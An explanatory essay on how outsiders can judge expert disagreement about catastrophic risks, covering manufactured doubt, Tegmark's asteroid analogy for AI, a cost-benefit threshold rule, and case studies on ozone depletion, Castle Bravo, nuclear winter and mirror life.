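Disagreement among experts is evidence against a danger only if a real danger would make experts less likely to disagree. Geologists disputed for decades that continents move, and palaeontologists disputed that an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs, but both claims proved right. Disagreement does count against a danger that would be easy to detect, such as a large asteroid a month from impact, because nearly every astronomer would see it. Experts could easily disagree about a danger from future AI systems even if it were real, because nobody has built those systems yet.

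When experts disagree, the truth may lie in the middle if they are making small, unrelated errors in measuring the same thing, but people often assume it does in other cases too. When doctors disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused ulcers, the truth wasn't halfway between the two views. The midpoint also depends on which experts take part. If one expert puts a risk at 20% and another at 10%, the middle is 15%, but a company can lower it to 10% by hiring a third to say 0%.

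Disagreement about one claim also doesn't undermine the rest of what experts know. Climate scientists who dispute whether climate sensitivity is 2°C or 5°C agree that it isn't zero. The sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 were far apart on extinction, but agreed almost exactly on the chance of very capable AI by 2100. Even if experts knew nothing about a threat, that wouldn't justify treating the risk as zero.

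Some cautious people instead treat a disputed threat as if the worst estimate were true, because underestimating it could be fatal. But the worst estimate depends heavily on how many experts are asked. If each expert has a 5% chance of exaggerating a risk tenfold, the chance that at least one does so is 23% among five experts and more than 99% among a hundred, even though the danger is the same. Anyone who applies this rule consistently must also accept the worst estimate of the harm that precautions could do, and may then find every option intolerable. Caution justifies giving great weight to a severe loss, but not exaggerating its probability.

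### Manufactured doubt

Disagreement is even weaker evidence when someone has paid for it. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American tobacco companies responded to early 1950s research linking smoking to cancer. They hired a public relations firm, funded research into other possible causes of cancer and told the public that the question remained open. An internal tobacco company memo from 1969 described doubt as "our product."

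Oreskes and Conway show that a few prominent physicists later used similar methods against climate science. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. He also helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which disputed the evidence for human-caused warming. Oreskes and Conway attribute much of this to ideology rather than money, because these physicists saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

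Honest dissenters usually say what would change their minds, answer criticism and hold their own claims to the standard they demand of others. People who manufacture doubt tend to repeat objections that others have already answered and demand more certainty than science can provide. By these signs, the sceptics of 2023 were honest dissenters, because they helped write questions whose answers could prove them wrong.

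The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn against relying on such signs in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They argue that nobody has found a reliable way to identify illegitimate dissent. Motives are hard to establish, people with bad motives can raise good objections, and a rule that silences paid sceptics may also silence honest ones. They also think scientists blame dissent for too much. People may oppose a climate policy because of its cost or because they distrust the institutions behind it, and discrediting a few sceptics won't change either reason.

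Their warning is consistent with the history. A scientist hired to deny a danger would deny it whatever the evidence showed, so the denial itself is not evidence. But the scientist's arguments may still be sound, and other people can check them, as critics of the US Department of Energy's 2025 climate report did when they answered it chapter by chapter. The same applies to warnings about AI from people whose careers depend on the danger, and to reassurance from companies that sell AI.

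Tobacco companies and those who denied human-caused warming were hiding how strong the evidence had become. Sceptics about extinction from AI have no comparable body of settled evidence to hide, so calling them merchants of doubt assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

### Tegmark's asteroid

In the magazine essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) asked readers to suppose that astronomers had discovered a large asteroid heading for the Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity would presumably rush to deflect it. Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least the same chance, yet the main responses had been denial, mockery and resignation.

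His figure came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which about 17% of the invited researchers answered. The respondents' median answer reached 10% only on a question about losing control of AI, and that question wasn't limited to extinction. His claim fits the December 2024 survey better, though that survey has the same problems with wording and low response.

Part of Tegmark's analogy between AI and an asteroid holds. People would not wait for astronomers to be certain before preparing for an impact, and a 10% chance of extinction would justify an enormous effort whatever the cause. Tegmark is also right that more immediate problems, such as bias or lost jobs, are no reason to ignore a larger one.

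But astronomers would rarely disagree in this way. Even at the height of the alarm over 2024 YR4, the three monitoring centres' estimates were less than one percentage point apart. If astronomers were as divided as AI researchers, people would suspect a serious fault in the data or the calculations. New observations will also usually reduce a 10% chance of an asteroid impact to zero or raise it towards certainty, but AI researchers can't make comparable observations that could settle the matter within weeks.

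Tegmark treats his critics' objections as denial of something anyone could see, answering them under headings such as "There is no asteroid". But many of these critics dispute that AI poses such a threat. A closer comparison would be a single blurred image that some astronomers take for an approaching asteroid and others for a flaw in the camera. It would be sensible to look again immediately and make inexpensive preparations, but harder to justify spending a large share of the world's income on a deflection mission.

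The remedies differ too. People could prevent AI by deciding not to build it, which isn't possible with an asteroid, so in this respect the analogy makes AI look harder to prevent than it is. But stopping AI would mean giving up whatever good it might do, while deflecting an asteroid deprives nobody of anything. Tegmark replies that AI's benefits are worth having only if people survive to enjoy them. That is true, but it doesn't show how large a benefit people should give up to avoid a disputed risk.

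### When disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the loss has probability p if nobody acts. The precaution is worth its cost, on average, when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

Experts who disagree about p should still recommend the same choice unless some of their estimates are above C / L and others are below it.

Take two engineers who put the chance that a dam will collapse in the next fifty years at 5% and 0.05%. A collapse would cost $400 million. What they recommend depends on which measure would be needed to prevent it:

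| Measure needed | Cost (C) | C / L | Engineer who says 5% | Engineer who says 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the drains | $100,000 | 0.025% | Do it | Do it |
| Lower the water level | $2 million | 0.5% | Do it | Don't |
| Rebuild the dam | $40 million | 10% | Don't | Don't |

The engineers' estimates differ by a factor of 100 in every row, but the town only needs to settle their dispute if the remedy is to lower the water.

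The same reasoning applies to the final medians of the 2023 collaboration, 0.12% and 20%. Suppose a government values avoiding an existential catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of world economic output and surely too low. A testing programme that cost $50 billion and had a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe would be worthwhile if p were above 0.05%, so both groups should support it. A long halt to AI development that cost $20 trillion and had an even chance of working would be worthwhile only if p were above 4%, so the groups should disagree about it.

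Some sceptics reasoned similarly. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity. When the organisers asked experts and superforecasters in 2022 how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The second sceptic's view is right for measures with small drawbacks but not for those with large ones, since a halt that is worthwhile at 25% may not be at 1%.

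The rule can't rank the options if extinction is treated as an infinite loss. C / L is then zero, so even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify any expense. Halting AI and refusing to halt it would both be justified, because each has some such chance. The rule therefore needs a finite value for L, though one is hard to choose.

Waiting for experts to agree leaves the threat in place in the meantime. In the dam example, the 5% estimate implies a risk of about 0.05% over the next six months, or an expected loss of $200,000. If a test of the core takes six months and costs $50,000, waiting for the result costs about $250,000 in total. Waiting is worthwhile if the test has more than a one-in-eight chance of showing that the town can safely avoid spending $2 million to lower the water. Waiting would be reckless if the dam might fail within weeks. For AI, waiting may bring little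 agreement, since Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of their best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030.

Mistaken precaution can also do great harm. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the evacuation and its aftermath contributed to the deaths of more than 2,000 people, many of them elderly, while the government has attributed one death to radiation. Restrictions on AI could delay medical treatments, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions could even raise the risk of extinction. These harms belong in C, and experts may disagree about them as much as they do about p. A mistaken precaution does less harm if it is easy to reverse. A town can refill a reservoir that it lowered unnecessarily, but lifting restrictions on AI would not help patients who had already died waiting for a delayed treatment.

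## How can an outsider tell a settled threat from a disputed one?

Most people can't check the science behind a warning, but they can find out how thoroughly experts have checked it. Six questions help:

| Question | What to look for | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which of the four claims do the experts agree on? | The exact sentence they endorsed | The original statement, or the summary of an official assessment |
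| 2. Is there a field that studies that claim? | Researchers who test the claim, not just mention it | Google Scholar; the publication lists of the experts quoted |
| 3. Has the model made a prediction that could have failed? | A dated forecast and a later measurement | Chapters on "model evaluation"; old editions of reports; the Internet Archive |
| 4. Do independent methods converge? | Different data, methods and authors | The data sources, authors and funders that papers list |
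| 5. Does new evidence narrow the spread? | The whole range at each date, not just the middle | Successive editions of the same assessment |
| 6. Do dissenters have a rival model with successes of its own? | Something their model predicted better | Comments and replies in journals; "cited by" lists |

People outside a field can use these questions to check for much of what Goldman and Miller look for, one claim at a time. A claim is well settled if researchers study it directly, the models behind it have passed tests they could have failed, separate methods give similar results, the estimates are converging, and no rival model works as well.

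An outsider can answer the first question by looking at the verbs. A statement that a danger "could" kill billions, or that researchers "cannot rule it out", is only a claim that the danger is possible, however terrible the outcome would be. Some bodies define their terms for probability. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

An outsider can answer the second question by searching for the claim rather than the topic. A search for "climate change" returns more papers than anyone could read, but adding "human extinction" leaves very few studies of the connection.

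The four cases below are difficult. People now know what happened in two of them, so a fair test is to ask the questions as of a date when nobody knew.

### Ozone depletion

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere unchanged. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

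Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Manufacturers called the theory unproven and asked governments to wait. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978.

A reader who asked the six questions in 1984 would have found good support for the mechanism. Atmospheric chemistry was an established field. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories, and instruments on balloons had detected both CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, as the theory predicted. Some critics blamed chlorine from volcanoes, but they had made no comparable successful predictions.

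The size of the loss was less certain. Nobody had clearly detected a worldwide decline, so estimates came from models. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to a narrower range of 2–4% in 1984, so the problem seemed to be getting smaller.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had flagged them as possible errors. The models' estimates had converged partly because they all left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. These reactions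 convert chlorine into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns.

Researchers proposed three main explanations for the Antarctic loss, and each made a different prediction:

| Explanation | What it predicted | What researchers found in 1986 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun had been unusually active and created nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone | High levels of nitrogen oxides | Unusually low levels |
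| Winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below | Plenty of the trace gases common lower down | Low levels of those gases |
| Cloud particles were activating chlorine from CFCs | Very high levels of chlorine monoxide | More than 100 times the usual level, with the least ozone where it was highest |

The questions work very well here. Dissenters had real rival models, and measurements eliminated two of the three within about two years.

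Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments justified it with the older forecast of gradual worldwide ozone loss, because the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute. The treaty also provided for regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

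Experts and governments can therefore agree on a remedy before they agree on how the worst damage happens. Manufacturers expected to find substitutes, which helped by keeping the cost of a mistake fairly low.

### Castle Bravo

The United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers' best estimate of the yield left out the contribution of lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, and the actual yield was two and a half times that estimate. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the US Navy didn't evacuate the people of Rongelap until about two days later.

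Most of the questions would have had reassuring answers in February 1954. The designers were among the best physicists in the world, their field was well established, and nobody is known to have proposed a rival model that predicted a much higher yield. A device tested in 1952 had also exploded with a force of about 10 megatons, which showed that the basic design worked.

But the 1952 device was fueled by liquid deuterium, not a lithium compound. Its success was evidence about the general principle, but not about how the new fuel would behave. An outsider using the third question will get the right warning only by asking whether the earlier test covered the part of the model that has changed.

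The answer to the fourth question is also a warning sign, because the designers had no independent way of estimating the yield that would have included the missing reaction. Even a careful repeat of the calculation would have left it out again. Outsiders could not have discovered any of this, because the work was secret.

Later tests in the same series showed how uncertain the predictions had been:

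| Test in 1954 | Expected yield | Actual yield | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 megatons | 15 megatons | 2.5 |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 megatons | 11 megatons | 2.75 |
| Koon, 7 April | 1 megaton | 0.11 megatons | 0.11 |

Koon came from a different laboratory, so the table doesn't measure the error of a single model. But it shows that skilled teams with a new technology could be wrong in either direction, and by as much as a factor of nine. The designers' range for Bravo, 4 to 8 megatons, allowed for uncertainty in the values they put into their model, but not for a reaction missing from it. Ord and colleagues' formula is meant to cover that possibility.

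### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to bring freezing temperatures inland, even in summer. By 1986 more detailed models gave milder results, which some researchers called a "nuclear autumn". Interest revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the planet by more than 1°C for several years.

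The US Congress later asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee had access to classified information about the smoke that nuclear fires might produce. It ran no models of its own, gave no estimate of the effects of any particular war, and left out radioactive fallout.

The review makes the first question easy to answer. Scientists understand fairly well how soot in the stratosphere would block sunlight and cool the ground. They know much less about how much soot would get there. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove particles within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere soot can stay for years. The amount depends on a chain of factors:

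soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel burned × share that reaches the stratosphere

The National Academies committee found serious gaps in what is known about all five. Researchers have mapped the fuel in cities less well than the fuel in forests. Past city fires may be poor guides, because building materials and safety standards have changed. Fire models often can't predict how high the smoke will rise, and nobody knows how much of it rain would wash out on the way up.

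These uncertainties multiply. If each of the five factors is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 4.7. If all five errors are in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 32.

The answer to the second question also depends partly on decisions made in wartime. Many early studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than exist today. Some also assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the National Academies committee thought about half was more likely. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Atmospheric scientists cannot determine which of these is closest to the war that might happen. The committee concluded that the uncertainty is greatest in the first and last steps, which are the fires and the responses of ecosystems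 and societies.

Nuclear winter models have a mixed predictive record. In 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Most of it stayed below about 6 km, and the effects were regional. Defenders of nuclear winter answered that separate oil fires can't lift smoke as high as a burning city could. That is a reasonable auxiliary assumption, but it means the Kuwait fires provide little evidence for or against the models.

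Nuclear winter models did better in 2017. Smoke from forest fires in Canada entered the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it about 10 km further in two months. The models had predicted this kind of heating. But the observation tested what happens to smoke already in the stratosphere, and the main dispute is about how much smoke a burning city would send there.

Both sides of that dispute have models. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a fire in an area like suburban Atlanta, and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and colleagues replied that the area held too little fuel for a firestorm and that the simulation stopped too soon. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that how high the smoke rises depends strongly on the amount of fuel. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish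 and David Romps showed that moisture matters too, since plumes may reach the stratosphere only with the heat released by condensing water. Researchers can tell from these papers what they need to measure, but nobody has validated any of the models against a burning modern city.

Studies of famine after nuclear war can't settle the matter, because they take the amount of soot as given. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could die, mostly from hunger, after a war between the United States and Russia. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues calculated that the world's maize harvest would fall by about 7% with the soot from a regional war and about 80% with the soot from a global one. Such studies could all agree and still be wrong if the soot estimate were wrong.

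The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes scientists as divided, and they are divided about the soot. The committee found that researchers had done too little modelling and had not tested their models thoroughly enough. It recommended coordinated comparisons of models, which climate modellers have run for decades. More than forty years after the first warning, the spread of estimates has not clearly narrowed. Even so, nobody disputes that the explosions themselves could kill many millions of people.

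### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left hand and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024). They argue that mirror bacteria might escape much of what normally keeps bacteria in check, because immune systems, predators and viruses often recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules. They "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They think making such an organism would take at least a decade, and recommend that nobody try unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily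 dangerous.

Support came quickly, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described an emerging scientific consensus that included leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe. In Think Global Health, proponents of a ban reported that researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a joint statement saying that mirror life should not be created without convincing evidence that it is safe. According to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*, a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and in 2026 the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board called for clear "red lines". Governments have been slower, and had not yet set out policy responses as of July 2026, according to Parker, Crawford and colleagues in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*.

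This agreement came without a direct test, because that would require making the organism. Researchers have tested parts of the argument instead. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to recognise an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. But *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that the outer capsules of some ordinary bacteria contain right-handed amino acids that can provoke antibodies, so mammals would not be completely defenceless. *Microbial Primer* adds that some of the body's antimicrobial molecules don't depend on handedness and might still work, though it is unclear what would prompt the body to produce them.

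Researchers can learn how a drug would affect a mirror bacterium by testing the drug's mirror image on an ordinary bacterium, because by symmetry the two effects should be the same. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* used this approach. A peer reviewer summarised its conclusion as that the mirror forms don't work as antibiotics or vaccines, and considered the subject already well established. Such experiments are real tests because their results can contradict a prediction, but they can't show whether a whole mirror bacterium would spread.

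Some of the dissent comes from people who work on the technology. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, argues in *Nature* that mirror organisms are well beyond present science. Zhu (2025) reports that his group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. The group has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins. He also suggests that a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do, because its surface sugars would vary more in handedness.

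The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington expects mirror bacteria to compete badly in the wild. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compared acting so early to banning the transistor because of cybercrime 30 years later. He also fears that restrictions would hold back useful research. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes speakers discussing new drugs and materials as well as the dangers.

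*Ecological constraints to mirror life* (Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, 2026) supported the dissenters with a mathematical model of competition between mirror and natural bacteria. Mirror bacteria would be unable to use much of the food around them, and the simulations suggested that natural bacteria would usually crowd them out.

Six researchers, five of whom had signed the original warning, published a reply in July 2026. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*, objected that the result depends on how the model treats deaths. Simple algebra shows why. Suppose natural bacteria die at a rate p from predators, viruses and other causes that mirror bacteria would escape, and at a rate d from everything else. If their population is stable, they must also reproduce at the rate d + p. Mirror bacteria have less food, so say they reproduce at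 a fraction f of that rate, but they die only at the rate d. They will spread if

f × (d + p) > d, or equivalently f > d / (d + p).

| Share of natural bacteria's deaths that mirror bacteria would escape | How fast mirror bacteria must reproduce to spread, compared with natural ones |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 100% |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 80% | More than 20% |

Many of the models that Pla-Mauri and colleagues emphasise correspond to the top row, where mirror bacteria with less food can't spread. Agashe and colleagues argue that the lower rows are more realistic for soil, surface waters and animal tissues, where predators, viruses and immune defences often cause most bacterial deaths. They add that mirror bacteria can invade when the model includes a predator that eats only natural bacteria. Pla-Mauri and colleagues treat that as a special case that applies mainly to ecosystems that are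 damaged or have unusually strong predators.

The reply comes largely from people with a stake in the original warning, so it is not independent support. But anyone can check whether the models behave as the reply describes, and ecologists can measure what kills bacteria in different places without making anything dangerous. The disagreement was vague and is now about a measurable quantity, which is progress even though the two sides' estimates still differ.

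No field yet studies the whole question. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a record of a September 2025 workshop, lists points that individual participants raised. One was that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another was a call for a research programme to narrow the gap between experts. The workshop was requested by a nonprofit whose advisory committee consists of eleven signatories of the 2024 warning, though the speakers included prominent sceptics such as Ellington.

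Experts agree most about the remedy. Even Zhu has joined an initiative to prevent the creation of organisms that could endanger health or the environment. He disagrees about when to restrict the research leading to them. He would use the first assembly of a self-replicating cell with normal handedness as a checkpoint, because he expects a mirror version to be much harder to make, which would leave time to act. A RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues the opposite, that there are few reliable early warning signs and that the first success could come too late for containment. The dispute is about how quickly one technical step would follow another, which nobody can yet measure.

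People can reasonably agree not to make mirror bacteria even while it is uncertain how severe the danger is, because the known benefits are small. Adamala and colleagues say that chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. If mirror bacteria were the only source of an important medicine, the same evidence of danger might leave experts much more divided.

### Scoring the questions

For ozone and Castle Bravo, we can tell whether each question would have given good guidance. Nobody knows the right answer yet in the other two cases, so for those the table shows only what an outsider would learn by asking the questions.

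| Question | Ozone, asked in 1984 | Castle Bravo, asked in February 1954 | Nuclear winter, asked in 2026 | Mirror life, asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed claim | Right: mechanism agreed, size of loss uncertain | Misled: experts agreed on a wrong yield | Cooling agreed, amount of soot disputed | Remedy largely agreed, severity uncertain |
| Field | Right about the mechanism | Misled | Strong on climate, weak on city fires | None for the whole question |
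| Prediction that could have failed | Right: mechanism tested, size of loss not | Right, if asked about the new fuel | Mixed record | Tests of parts only |
| Independent methods | Right: only models gave the size of the loss | Right, but the answer was secret | Too few comparisons | Several for the parts, none for the whole |
| Narrowing spread | Misled | No answer | Not clearly | Not yet |
| Rival model | Right about the mechanism | Misled: no rival existed | Yes, but untested on a modern city | Yes, but untested |

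The question about predictions worked best, provided the outsider checked exactly what the prediction had tested. The chlorine theory passed tests of its mechanism, and the 1952 explosion was a success, but neither result tested the number that mattered most. It also helps to ask how the case now being predicted differs from the one in which the model succeeded.

The least reliable question was whether the spread of estimates had narrowed. Between 1979 and 1984, estimates of ozone loss became smaller and closer together because researchers had revised the chemistry in their models. After 1985, the range of explanations narrowed because researchers had measured the air inside the ozone hole. Narrowing deserves much more trust when it follows measurements of the disputed quantity itself, as it did when telescopes tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4. An outsider can usually find out whether new measurements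 or revised models caused the narrowing by reading an assessment's explanation of why the figure changed.

The question about dissenters didn't help when there weren't any. A lack of serious rivals in an open field suggests that people have looked for errors and found none, but in a small or secret field it may just mean that few people have looked. The question can also make a settled threat look disputed, since a company can pay for a rival model, as tobacco companies did, so the rival model's successes matter more than its existence.

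Four difficult cases can't show how often the questions work. To find out, someone would have to answer them for a large collection of past warnings, including the many that people have forgotten because nothing happened, without knowing how each warning turned out.

An outsider also can't use these questions to detect an error that everyone shares, such as a reaction they all left out. The outsider can only learn that nobody has tested the point where such an error could be. Calling a threat disputed doesn't mean that people should wait to act, especially when a precaution requires as little as not making mirror bacteria.

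The questions also apply only after someone has given a warning, so they can't help with a danger that nobody has noticed. Molina and Rowland had warned about the ozone layer, but not about a sudden loss over Antarctica. The British scientists found it because their station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.
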